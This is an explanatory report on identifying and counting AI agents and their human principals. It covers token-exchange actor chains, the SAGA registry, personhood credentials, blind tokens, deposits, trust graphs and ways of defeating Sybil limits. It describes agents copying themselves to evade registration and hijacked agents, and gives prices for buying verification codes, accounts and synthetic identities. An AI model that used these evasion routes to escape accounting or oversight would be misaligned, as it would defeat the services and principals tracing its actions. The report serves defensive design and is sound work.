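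The supplier can read the history afterwards, but the issuer's signature shows only that the issuer wrote the list, not that each agent took part or that the list is complete. If a server along the way dropped the purchasing agent, the supplier would see a shorter chain that looked normal. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 doesn't define how to preserve and validate the path from one exchange to the next. It proposes six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain a service can see.

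Names can also be ambiguous. "Helper-17" identifies an agent only together with the server that issued the name. If all fifty helpers log in under one shared name, the chain can't show which of them acted. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that tokens have no consistent way to record each actor's type, so the supplier may not know whether "helper-17" is a program or a temporary worker.

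Despite these gaps, investigators can usually identify the principal, but they can't tell which agent made the mistake. This matters most when several companies run the agents in one chain.

### How SAGA registers users and agents

A token chain connects an agent to an account, but RFC 8693 doesn't establish who owns the account. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connects the agent to the account and the account to its owner. The team built and tested the system, whereas most earlier proposals for agent identity had not been implemented. SAGA is for agents that run on people's own devices and contact one another over the internet. A central service, the Provider, keeps separate registries of users and agents.

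The shop owner first registers as a user, choosing an email address as an identifier, setting a passphrase, and creating a key for signing documents. An outside authority certifies that the key belongs to that address. The Provider then asks an external identity service to confirm that the owner is a real person, and opens the account if no account exists under that address.

Next, the owner registers each agent. An agent's identifier combines the owner's identifier with a name, as in "owner@shop.example:purchasing". The owner creates the agent's keys and signs a record of them and of the agent's device and network address. The Provider verifies the signatures, checks that no other agent has the same identifier or address, and adds its own signature. Any agent that the purchasing agent later contacts can verify these signatures and read the owner's identifier in the purchasing agent's identifier.

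Each agent also has a *contact policy*, a list of rules about who may contact it and how often. In an example from Syros and colleagues, the policy allows any agent at a certain company 25 contacts, any calendar agent there 10 and Alice's calendar agent 15. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules and gets 15 contacts because the most specific rule applies.

The contacts are *one-time keys*, which the owner of the receiving agent creates in advance and leaves with the Provider. For example, when the purchasing agent tries to contact a supplier's sales agent, the Provider checks the sales agent's policy, gives the purchasing agent one key and reduces its remaining allowance by one.

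The two agents then use the key to compute a shared secret by a standard method, the Diffie-Hellman exchange. The sales agent knows a secret number a behind the one-time key, whose public part is gᵃ. The purchasing agent has a long-term secret b, with public part gᵇ. Each raises the other's public part to the power of its own secret:

(gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

In practice, the agents do this arithmetic in a setting where nobody who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ can feasibly compute the shared secret. The sales agent uses that secret to encrypt an access token with an expiry time and a request limit. The purchasing agent attaches the token to every request. When the token expires or reaches its limit, the purchasing agent must get another key from the Provider.

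The token also contains the purchasing agent's long-term public key, so an agent with different keys can't use it. If the purchasing agent misbehaves, the supplier can change its policy to block it. The owner can deactivate the purchasing agent but not anyone else's agents.

These checks add little delay. Registering an agent takes about a fifth of a second. In the fastest task that Syros and colleagues tested, submitting an expense report, the protocol took less than 0.6 percent of the total time.

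SAGA traces an agent directly to its principal, but it keeps no record of which agent started which. Only users can register agents, so the purchasing agent can't register its own helpers. Either the owner must register all fifty, or the helpers must work under the purchasing agent's identity, which Syros and colleagues treat as an attack.

### Does a copied agent stay within its parent's powers?

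An agent might make an unregistered copy of itself and pass its keys and tokens to the copy. Syros and colleagues argue that the copy then has the original agent's identity and can't do more than the original could.

For contact with other SAGA agents, this is largely right. The parent and all its copies share one identifier, so they draw on the same allowance of one-time keys from the Provider. The sales agent counts the requests made with each token, whichever copy sends them. If the policy allots 10 keys and each token permits 10 requests, the parent and fifty copies can make 100 requests between them, the same as the parent alone. For these contacts, SAGA has the shared balance that many delegation schemes lack. If the owner deactivates the parent, the copies can't get new keys either.

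But SAGA controls only contacts between agents, and an agent can also use tools and data on the device where it runs. Syros and colleagues include copies on another user's device in their threat model, and such a copy might find files or programs there that the parent never had. It could then do more than the parent, even if it had no additional contacts. The other user needs separate limits on what programs may do on that device.

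Copies of an agent also make tracing harder. The supplier's log identifies the purchasing agent and its owner, but not which copy acted. If a hijacker made the copies, all their actions are traced to the victim. The registered record includes a device and network address, but the published protocol doesn't include a check that a request comes from there. Such a check could expose copies on other machines.

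In one test, an agent tried to register copies of itself as new agents and failed, because opening a user account requires a human. Once the account is open, registering an agent takes the owner's passphrase and signing key but no further human check. Syros and colleagues assume that these credentials stay secret, so owners must keep them where their own agents can't read them.

### Does unique registration prevent Sybil attacks?

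Syros and colleagues also say that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks because every agent needs a unique identity and must be registered. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in conference slides: "Unique user-linked identities prevent mass agent creation."

Unique registration prevents two agents from having the same name and stops an attacker from registering agents under someone else's name, but it doesn't stop one user from registering fifty agents, as the shop owner would in a Sybil attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* describes a Sybil swarm as made up of "many distinct, individually-valid agent identities", and SAGA would accept all of them.

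Syros and colleagues define a user as the owner of one or more agents. They say a user will have only one instance of an agent on each device, but the registration steps don't limit how many differently named agents one person may have. At the speeds they measured, the computation for fifty registrations would take about eleven seconds. None of the eight attacks they tested involved a user with many registered agents.

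The contact policies make extra agents worthwhile because the Provider keeps a separate count for each agent that makes contact. For example, the supplier's sales agent might allot 10 keys to each of the shop owner's agents, with 10 requests per token.

| What the owner runs | Keys available | Requests possible | What the supplier sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One registered agent | 10 | 100 | one agent |
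| One registered agent and fifty unregistered copies | 10 | 100 | one agent |
| Fifty registered agents | 500 | 5,000 | fifty agents with one owner |

SAGA therefore limits the rule-breaking copies more effectively than it limits the compliant registered agents. The sales agent's total supply of keys limits access, but if fifty agents use all the keys, other customers can't get in until the supplier adds more.

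SAGA's published rules count agents rather than principals. This is simple to fix, because every agent's identifier begins with its owner's identifier. The Provider could keep one count per user, so that all fifty agents shared the 10 keys. The supplier could also block all fifty with one rule, and a marketplace could use the same identifiers to give each owner one vote.

Counting users works only if each person has one account. The Provider checks that an account is new, but it identifies users by email address, and many people have several. The outside identity service would therefore have to establish that each user is human and hasn't registered before. The Provider also has to be honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) points out that a compromised Provider could admit users without checking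 them.

### NIST's ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published by NIST in October 2026, sets out ten principles for systems that manage agents' identities. The principles draw on more than 600 responses to a February paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat every agent as having its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. They call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for people to be involved when the stakes rise.

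This rules out impersonation as normal practice, since an agent logged as its owner has no identity of its own in the log. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. It plans to run demonstrations in business and consumer settings and then publish detailed guidance.

Human approval is a weak point in any such record. In the same post, Fisher also warned against overusing approvals because, according to Biometric Update, constant requests will tire people out. If 50 agents each ask the owner to approve ten steps, the log will contain 500 approvals, and few of them will be good evidence that the owner read the request.

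### AUDIT and records the agent can't write alone

The IETF has received a proposal to standardise such records. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF session on the subject, which the IETF declined on July 6. In September, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) set out a revised version of the design. It remains a draft by two individuals and has no formal standing as a standard.

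One example is a traveller who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Ordinary logs might show that each system did something, but not whose agent caused the mistake or who owes the traveller a refund.

The design has four types of record. For the saucepans, they might contain the following:

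- An *interaction record* contains the owner's request to find next season's stock.
- A *delegation record* states that the purchasing agent let helper 17 request quotes until 18:00.
- An *action record* states that helper 17 accepted terms for 400 saucepans.
- An *authorization transition record* notes any change in permissions, such as the owner's approval of an order. In this case there is none.

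All the records share a trace number, and each refers to the event that led to it, so an auditor can start from the saucepans and work back to the owner's original sentence. The missing approval would show that the helper exceeded its authority. Unlike the "act" list in a token, the delegation chain has a rule against removing or reordering earlier entries.

Because Kühlewind and Birkholz don't trust the agent to document its own conduct, their design has the user, the agent and the service each produce records. The service records the request it received, not the agent's account of it. A separate audit service stores the records and can enter them in a public log that only allows additions. The log issues a receipt so that nobody can plausibly deny later that the record existed. *Attestation*, which is also optional, provides evidence of what software was running and how it was configured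 when the agent acted.

The trace number also lets services follow a customer from site to site, so the draft allows the number to be encrypted or to differ for each service. The records help only after the fact, and Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open whether the same data could be used to stop an agent in time.

They also say that the design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. A malicious principal who runs both the agents and the audit store would control much of the evidence, but they expect independent records from services to expose false entries. In the dispute over the saucepans, though, the supplier profits from the order and writes the service's record of it. The owner would need a copy of helper 17's records that neither side can change.

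## How can a service count the people behind agents instead of the agents?

For its supplier ratings, the marketplace has to detect that 51 votes come from one shop owner, ideally without asking every voter for a passport. A complete record of who accepted the terms for 400 saucepans doesn't help with this. An owner disputing an order has good reason to keep such records, but an owner who wants 51 votes will try to hide the connection between them.

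### What Douceur proved about strangers

Douceur asked how well a network can tell its members apart without an authority that vouches for them. Two machines together can do something that one can't do alone, so the network can give every name a task at the same time and admit only the names that complete it.

The task might be a puzzle in which the network sends a random number y, and each participant has to find numbers x and z such that a hash of all three ends in a set number of zeros. A hash function turns any input into a short code that looks random, so the participant has to search by trial and error. Each additional zero doubles the work, but checking an answer takes one step.

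The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, and this is where the test fails. If r of the weakest machines can pass as r participants, then an actor with r times the resources of one such machine can do so too:

names the actor can pass off as separate = actor's resources / resources of the weakest honest participant

That is essentially the whole proof. A good test can hold the actor to about r names but can't get the number any lower.

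The network must also test all the names at the same time. If it tests one name on Monday and another on Tuesday, the same machine can solve both puzzles, and an actor with only the minimum resources can eventually register any number of names. A storage test partly avoids this, because the network can give each name a large file to keep and ask for random excerpts later, but honest participants then have to fill most of their disks with test data.

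Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an actor who gets ten names admitted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. And if members test newcomers at different times, even one weak machine can get several names admitted. It presents one name to ten honest members, then another to the next ten, and so on. With 100 honest members, it ends up with ten names that the whole network accepts.

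Douceur proved this under unusually favorable conditions, where every message arrives and nobody can block the network. The results don't depend on AI, and computing power was already unequally distributed in 2002. But people had roughly equal amounts of attention, and a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to screen out bots, tests for it. Nobody can solve fifty at once, although by 2010 people were selling solutions for as little as a dollar per thousand. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) cites a program that passes every challenge in one widely used CAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. The test now measures computing power instead of attention, and for computing power r can be in the thousands.

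Douceur's exception is a trusted authority, and many services rely on one without saying so. A site that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers each person gets. Phone companies never promised to do that, and virtual numbers are easy to buy.

### One credential per person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes issuers that enforce such a limit by giving each eligible person at most one credential. The issuer first runs a check that includes an offline step, such as meeting the person or examining a physical document. A government might offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. The credential expires or requires a new check from time to time, which limits the damage if someone steals it or passes it on.

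The holder can then prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which person. They have one pseudonym for each service, different from the others, so the website can recognise them if they come back under another name without knowing their identity.

In a simple version, the owner's wallet (an app that stores credentials) holds a long random number, the secret, which the issuer has certified. To join a site, the wallet computes

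pseudonym = hash(secret, name of the site)

The same two inputs always give the same code, and nobody can work back from the code to the secret. With invented codes, the marketplace and a second site might see the following:

| Who joins | Site | Pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's helper 1 | marketplace | 7f3a |
| The owner's helper 1,000 | marketplace | 7f3a |
| The owner's helper 1 | trade forum | c21e |
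| Another shop's agent | marketplace | 09bd |

All thousand helpers have the same pseudonym, 7f3a, at the marketplace, so the marketplace can give them one vote, one free allowance and one purchase limit between them. If it bans 7f3a, the owner can't return with a new helper. The trade forum sees a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell from the pseudonyms that they share a customer.

The owner could try to cheat by making up a new secret for each helper. To prevent this, the wallet attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. This one shows that the issuer certified the secret and that the wallet computed the pseudonym from that secret and this site's name. The marketplace can check the proof without learning the secret. The issuer isn't involved at this point and doesn't learn that the owner joined.

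The secret has to be random. If it were a nine-digit tax number, the marketplace could compute the pseudonym for all one billion possible numbers and look up the owner. The wallet should also keep the secret from the helpers and produce their proofs for them, because a hijacked helper that knew the secret could pose as the owner on every site.

A site could also allow each person more than one account. Adler and colleagues mention a limit of three unlinked accounts. The wallet could support this by including a number from 1 to 3 among the hash's inputs and proving that the number is in that range.

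National identity systems can use a related method. In *bpK#* (2026), the pseudonym is a key that the user and the service share, computed from the user's secret and the service's public key, much as in the Diffie-Hellman exchange. The user proves that a central authority signed the user's key. But that authority also generates everyone's keys, so it could compute the pseudonyms if it kept copies. Adler and colleagues want a system in which even an issuer that works with the websites can't do this.

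### Tokens that a person's programs can share

Porcelli's design, last revised in October 2026, extends the idea to a person's programs and uses mostly existing parts. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet contains state-issued identity data, and each person's set must be unique within that state. Websites can't easily ask for this data themselves because each would have to register with the authorities, and the data could let them recognise the same person elsewhere. Instead, a single registered issuer checks the wallet and hands out up to k anonymous tokens per person in each period. The person's browser or agents spend one token to open a session at a site.

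The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them. In simplified form, the browser picks a random number m, which will be the token, and another random number r to hide it. The issuer has a public exponent e and a secret exponent d that undo each other. The browser sends

m × rᵉ

and the issuer raises this to the power d:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

The browser divides by r and keeps mᵈ, which is the issuer's signature on m. Anyone can check it by raising it to the power e. But the issuer saw only m × rᵉ, which could hide any token, so it can't recognise m when a site later shows it the token.

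Porcelli lets people hand their tokens to programs. Suppose k is 200 a month and each session lasts an hour, at up to 60 pages a minute. The owner can then fetch at most

200 × 60 × 60 = 720,000

pages a month from any one site, whether one helper does the reading or fifty do. The issuer's limit on tokens per person acts as a shared balance, and the site doesn't need to know how many agents there are.

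Tokens don't limit votes well, however. The marketplace can't tell whether two tokens come from the same person, so the owner could vote 200 times. And k has to be well above one, because it currently also limits how many sessions a person can open across all sites. Porcelli leaves comments and votes to a later version in which the wallet derives one pseudonym per site, as in the table above. The specifications for zero-knowledge proofs in EU wallets don't yet include such pseudonyms.

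Even the limit of 200 doesn't hold yet. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates for it, and current wallet rules let a user delete that pseudonym and create another. The owner would only have to present the identity data again to get 200 more tokens. A device may also host several wallets. Accepting several issuers loosens the limit further:

visitors one person can be on a site ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … for all the issuers the site accepts

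Three issuers with 200 tokens each would allow 600 sessions, and an issuer that signs without checking would remove the limit altogether.

Other current schemes use different kinds of proof. According to Porcelli, World scans people's irises and reports about 18 million verified people. PACT, a project to build anonymous credentials into browsers, relies on something scarce that a person already has, such as a subscription or a phone number. It detects repeat use with a code that depends on the credential and the period but not on the site. A person who visits two sites in one period would therefore show both the same code, so PACT either makes the visits linkable or has to restrict the person to one site.

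All of these schemes control how many participants get in. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that once participants are in, their influence may depend on something they can accumulate or transfer. If the marketplace weighted votes by money spent, admitting each person only once would make little difference. The limit also depends on people not selling or lending their credentials.

### Deposits and fees

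A service without a trusted issuer can charge for each name. Charging is a resource test in which the resource is money, so Douceur's first result applies, and someone with fifty times as much to spend can buy fifty times as many names.

Suppose the marketplace asks every account for a $20 deposit and returns it after a month. To outvote the 49 other shops, the owner needs 49 extra accounts and must deposit an extra $980. At 5 percent annual interest, tying up that money for a month costs about $4. A refundable deposit therefore deters almost nobody unless the marketplace can catch cheats and keep their deposits.

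If it catches one fleet in five and keeps all the deposits, the owner expects to lose 0.2 × 49 × D, where D is the deposit per account. When winning is worth $5,000, deterrence requires

D > 5,000 / (0.2 × 49) ≈ $510

A shopkeeper would have to put down $510 to give one honest opinion of a saucepan supplier. Most shopkeepers wouldn't bother, but a large chain would hardly notice the expense. Adler and colleagues also object that payments are hardest on people with low incomes and are too weak to stop the most profitable abuse.

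A deposit per agent also penalises the wrong behaviour. The owner's fifty helpers would need $25,500 in deposits just to ask for quotes, even though nobody counts those requests.

Charges work better when they rise with the harm someone could do under a name. A $500 deposit to hold $500 of customers' money is reasonable, and an actor gains nothing by splitting it across ten names. This only works where the service can cap the harm, as one design for agent payments does.

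### Trust graphs

On some blockchain markets, anyone can register an agent, and agents choose and pay service providers without human review. More than 550,000 agent identities had been registered by October 2026. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for such registries, lets agents rate one another, but the ratings are very cheap to manipulate. On three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues measured, one perfect rating, which cost between 0.25 and 5.5 cents to submit, was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100.

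*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) replaces the rating with a limited amount of trust, measured in money. Suppose the shop trusts a wholesaler's agent for up to $50, and the wholesaler trusts a packaging seller for up to $20. The shop can then pay the packaging seller up to $20 along this path. A $20 payment reserves $20 of trust on each link, so no other payment can use it in the meantime. If the shop is satisfied, the system releases the reservation and adds a direct link worth $20 from the shop to the seller. If the shop complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost. If the shop reports nothing before a deadline, the system releases the reservation without adding a link.

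Now suppose a fraudster has earned $20 of trust from one honest agent and $30 from another. The fraudster creates 10,000 more agents that trust one another with millions. Every path from an honest agent to any of them still has to cross one of the two original links, so at any moment

what honest agents stand to lose ≤ trust that honest agents have extended to the fraudster's agents

which is $50 here. The number of false agents doesn't appear in the formula. Douceur's objection to vouching was that a few accepted names could vouch for an unlimited number of others. Here they can still do so, but the newcomers have to share the $50.

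The guarantee assumes that honest buyers report on time, that the underlying blockchain works, and that certain agents, called TrustRoots, are honest, because all trust starts with them. A new seller can buy its first trust from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust, so ten names that pay $5 each get no more trust in total than one name that pays $50.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a network derived from Ethereum transactions and added up to 10,000 false identities. Under two simpler rules, based on the number or the value of positive reviews, 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one, while under AgentValve the amount didn't change. This result confirms that the software's behavior matches the theorem, but the test couldn't show whether real buyers would extend their trust wisely.

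This protection also blocks payments between honest agents, since many of them lack a path to one another. The Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and only 1,628 links. Even with the loosest path-length limits tested, only half of the sampled payments went through, and 44 percent were impossible under any limits because there was too little trust along the way. On a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, almost all payments succeeded when the system could split them over two or more paths. An ordinary payment cost between 4 and 21 cents to authorise.

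The bound also applies only at a given moment. A fraudster who delivers an honest $20 order gets another $20 of trust and can later cheat with it. If buyers discover a fault after the deadline, the system has already released the reservation, so the fraudster can use the same trust again. A hostile buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good service. Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss is at most H − 1 times what the hostile buyers have paid honest sellers, where H is the longest path allowed. With paths of up to six links, the limit is $5 of trust for every dollar paid.

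AgentValve doesn't count the people behind the agents. Payments don't require that count, because what matters is how much money is at risk. The marketplace would have to modify AgentValve to use it for ratings, but Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, SumUp, that limits votes in a similar way.

### Detecting clusters

A service can also admit everyone and then look for accounts that seem to share an owner. Online marketplaces already search for fake reviews this way, using account details and behaviour. Reid and colleagues recommend the method for agents too, but they class it as a means of recovery, since false accounts must act before anyone can detect them.

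A service can trace where accounts got their funds to find those that may be controlled by the same person. Xiong and colleagues, whose figures Zhang and colleagues report, checked which account had first sent funds to each reviewer in the ERC-8004 registries. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as part of possible coordinated campaigns. Without those reviewers, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback. A shared source of funds suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because a company that sets up accounts for its staff would produce the same pattern.

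False alarms matter more than they might seem to, because most accounts are usually honest. Suppose a large marketplace has 990,000 honest accounts and 10,000 that belong to fleets. Its detector catches 95 percent of the fleet accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones. It then flags

9,500 + 19,800 = 29,300

accounts, two thirds of which are innocent. A marketplace that banned them all would do more harm than the fleets in many cases. It could reasonably give the flagged accounts less weight in the ratings, or ask them for a personhood credential.

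AI agents make both kinds of error more likely. If two honest shops use the same purchasing agent, their accounts may write alike and be active at the same hours, while one owner's agents may look nothing alike. Timing gave away the four busiest commenters on Moltbook, but an operator who knew about that test could have added random delays. Adler and colleagues expect that agents will eventually imitate human behaviour well enough to defeat such filters. Clues that cost money to hide, such as the source of funds, will probably stay useful longer than clues in the text.

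### Organisations

These proposals leave open how a service should count a company. Adler and colleagues define a person as a human being, which excludes corporations, and Porcelli uses only the EU identity data for humans. Yet companies have the best reasons to run thousands of agents, and the owner of a kitchenware shop may well be acting for a company.

A service could count the employees who start the agents. A chain with 1,000 buyers would then get 1,000 votes in the supplier ratings, all cast under the instructions of one purchasing department. If the service counts companies instead, the chain and the corner shop get one vote each, which seems right for ratings. But if the shop owner registers twenty genuine companies, they get twenty votes. EU rules also provide identity data for legal persons, which can show that two agents belong to the same company, but not that two companies have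 the same owner.

Registering a company costs more than opening an account, so registration acts as a fee and has all the weaknesses of other fees. A service with a lot at stake could ask who controls each company and count those people. That would catch the twenty companies, but it would require the kind of identity check that anonymous credentials are meant to avoid. Such a check is easier to justify for companies than for individuals, because companies already have to disclose a lot in order to trade.

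The right unit to count also depends on what the service is sharing out. A supplier that limits each customer to two discounted mixers can count companies. A data service doesn't need to count anyone if large customers pay for what they use. For websites, Porcelli proposes a separate entrance for machines that identify themselves. A search engine's crawlers sign their requests with a key that identifies the operator, and each site decides whether to admit them and on what terms. A company with 10,000 agents could use the same entrance and negotiate one limit for all of them. It would give up anonymity, but nobody would have to treat its agents as people.

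### Why an agent can't have a personhood credential of its own

Proof of personhood depends on facts about bodies, so it can't be used to certify each agent as a unique agent. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) describes an especially direct version, the pseudonym party, where everyone who attends an event receives one anonymous token. This works because a person has only one body and can't be in the queue twice.

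Someone can copy an agent at almost no cost, and after that there is no fact about which copy is the original. Otsuka and colleagues describe a single agent identity that runs in hundreds of copies, each presenting the same valid credential. Every check succeeds because the signature and the model are both correct. A service can make copying more expensive by tying the credential to one particular piece of secure hardware, but it is then counting machines, so an actor with r machines still passes as r participants.

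Standards written for agents are also at an early stage. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that only two of the 13 proposed Ethereum standards that directly concern AI agents are final. A service could still try to tell agents apart by model fingerprints, statements from operators or financial stakes. Fingerprints look like the weakest of these. The service would count a thousand shops that use the same model as one, because they share a fingerprint, but it could count one owner as many if that owner slightly altered each copy of the model. A statement from the operator is useful, but the service would still have to identify the principal. A stake, like other deposits, favours people with more money.

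*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes that humans prove who they are by existing means, that agents separately prove what software they run, and that a signed delegation connect each agent to a human. A service that wants to share out influence would count the connected humans rather than the agents.

### The missing issuer

Reid and colleagues find that no institution has the standing to issue identities to every agent on the open internet, and that the agents and their owners fall under many different legal systems. A commercial platform can certify the agents it hosts but has no reason to certify others. People who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to find one.

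The general standards for digital credentials are mature, so the obstacle is mostly institutional. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with the web before Let's Encrypt, a free automated service whose certificates for secure web connections became nearly universal. They suggest that a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents, but none has taken this on. Someone would also have to announce when a credential is no longer valid. Decentralised systems usually rely instead on credentials that expire quickly, which doesn't suit an agent that runs for months.

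The comparison with Let's Encrypt is perhaps too encouraging. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, which software can do in seconds, but not how many addresses the applicant has. A similar service for agents would give every agent a reliable name, and the shop owner could still collect fifty-one of them. SAGA's registry has the same gap when it counts agents separately. To count people, an issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone already admitted, which is slow, expensive and intrusive. States have already done this for their residents, which is why Porcelli starts from state identity data.

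### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Many people would happily prove they are human but don't want a record of every site they visit. The cryptography addresses much of this concern. With one pseudonym per site or blind tokens, a site doesn't learn the visitor's name, and the issuer doesn't learn where the visitor went. Adler and colleagues add that the realistic alternative may be worse, because services overwhelmed by false accounts could demand full identification.

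Some information still leaks. In Porcelli's current design, the state can learn who holds tokens and how often they collect more if it runs the issuer or the issuer shares its records with it. If someone collects tokens and visits a site a minute later, the issuer and the site can compare times and guess who visited. Each token also identifies its issuer, which may reveal the holder's country. Sites can still link visits by network address, as they can today, unless the visitor hides it with an anonymity network such as Tor.

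The reply on exclusion is less complete. Porcelli's scheme shuts out anyone without an EU identity or a suitable personal device. Iris scans shut out people who won't accept them, and pseudonym parties are difficult for anyone who can't travel. Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers that rely on different evidence, so that someone without a passport can use another route. But each issuer gives a person one credential, and issuers that can't compare their records can't tell who already has one elsewhere. With five issuers, the shop owner could cast five votes. That is far fewer than 51, and Adler and colleagues accept it in order to give people a choice of issuer. In a close vote among fifty shops, those five votes might still decide the result, especially if most owners don't collect all five credentials.

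A service can reduce exclusion by asking for a credential only where the number of people matters. The marketplace could let anyone browse, buy and write reviews, and require the credential only for votes that count toward a supplier's score. People without a credential could still use the marketplace, though they would have less influence.

Issuers also gain power, because they can refuse to give someone a token. A state can also cut off a person's future tokens by cancelling their identity data. Several competing issuers would limit this power, and so would tokens that stay valid until the end of the period. But if most sites rely on state identity data, neither helps much against a state that wants to exclude someone permanently.

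An issuer can also invent people by secretly signing extra credentials. With 10,000 of them, it can outvote everyone, and the anonymity that protects honest users makes the extra votes hard to find. Porcelli proposes removing dishonest issuers from the list that sites trust, but nobody has decided who should maintain that list. Pseudonym parties offer a better check, because the organisers publish the list of tokens and anyone who attended can compare its length with the number of people in the room. But parties in different cities have to take place at the same time, or one person could attend several. Douceur's condition that tests be simultaneous therefore applies to people as well as machines.

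## How could an actor evade these rules?

Suppose the marketplace now gives each verified person one vote on its suppliers. The shop owner's 51 agents share one vote, so the owner can win only by undermining something the marketplace relies on. The rules about inheritance, tracing and counting depend on six assumptions, and each assumption allows a different kind of evasion.

| Assumption | How an actor can break it |
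|---|---|
| Each credential belongs to a different person | Buy, rent or steal identities |
| Different people decide separately | Get them to act together |
| Every agent is registered | Run agents outside the registry |
| The user of a credential is its rightful holder | Pass the credential on |
| An agent acts for its principal | Hijack the agent |
| The registry follows its own rules | Corrupt the registry |

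### Buying, renting and stealing identities

The weakest identity checks require only a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the verification codes that sites send to new users. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025. It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. The figures come from an index, introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), that tracks daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

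The owner needs 49 extra accounts to outvote the other 49 shops. They would cost about $13 at the American price and $242 at the Japanese one. But some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21 percent of the time, and codes from another worked more than 90 percent of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Many platforms recognise and block virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

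Stricter SIM rules seem to raise prices, but they protect a platform only if buyers can't use numbers from a cheaper country. On Facebook, few readers will notice that an account posting about American politics was verified in Russia. WhatsApp and Telegram, however, show the phone number and therefore the country. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram, but the researchers found no link with elections on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that platforms label each account with its country of origin, although many vendors already sell ways around such labels.

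These prices may still overstate what an attacker pays, because one phone number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked through an example with prices from 2013 and 2014, the only complete set they found. A single-use code cost $0.14, and an email address and a solved CAPTCHA added $0.0057 per account. A SIM card could also cost $0.14, but it served at least five accounts:

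one code per account: 0.14 + 0.0057 = $0.1457

five accounts per SIM card: 0.14/5 + 0.0057 = $0.0337

A service that relied on the first figure would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 4.3. At $0.42 per SIM card, the top of the price range, the factor is 1.6.

With SIM cards at $0.42, if codes became more expensive, honest users who need one account would pay more, while an attacker with SIM cards would pay the same as before. Maleki and colleagues show that a cap on accounts per phone number works better. A limit of three removes the whole advantage of using SIM cards, since each account then costs at least $0.14 ($0.42/3), and it doesn't affect people with a single account. But it would hurt people who have good reason to keep several accounts on one number.

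Services sometimes have good reasons to loosen such caps. In 2023, Tor raised its limit on relays (the servers that carry its users' traffic) from two to eight per internet address because addresses were scarce. An attacker who wanted to run a quarter of the relays that help users find hidden sites would have needed 938 relays under either limit, but the new limit reduced the number of addresses needed from 469 to 118. Maleki and colleagues estimate that the change made this attack between 8 and 72 percent cheaper, depending on how the price of an address compares with the cost of running a relay. They have no evidence that anyone exploited the change.

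An actor can also buy accounts that already have a history, which gets around any rule that gives newcomers little weight. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on a single marketplace, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million. Sales with a disclosed price totaled only $1.16 million, so asking prices are a poor guide to actual trade. Accounts are sold openly. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted more than 38,000 listings on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums. A service could make these purchases less useful by attaching reputation to a personhood credential instead of an account.

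Document checks cost more to defeat. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities, said to pass the checks that banks run on new customers, sell for as little as $200. A service that keeps copies of its users' documents may also make those users easier to impersonate elsewhere if the copies leak. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) describes a leak of scanned identity documents allegedly traced to IDScan.net.

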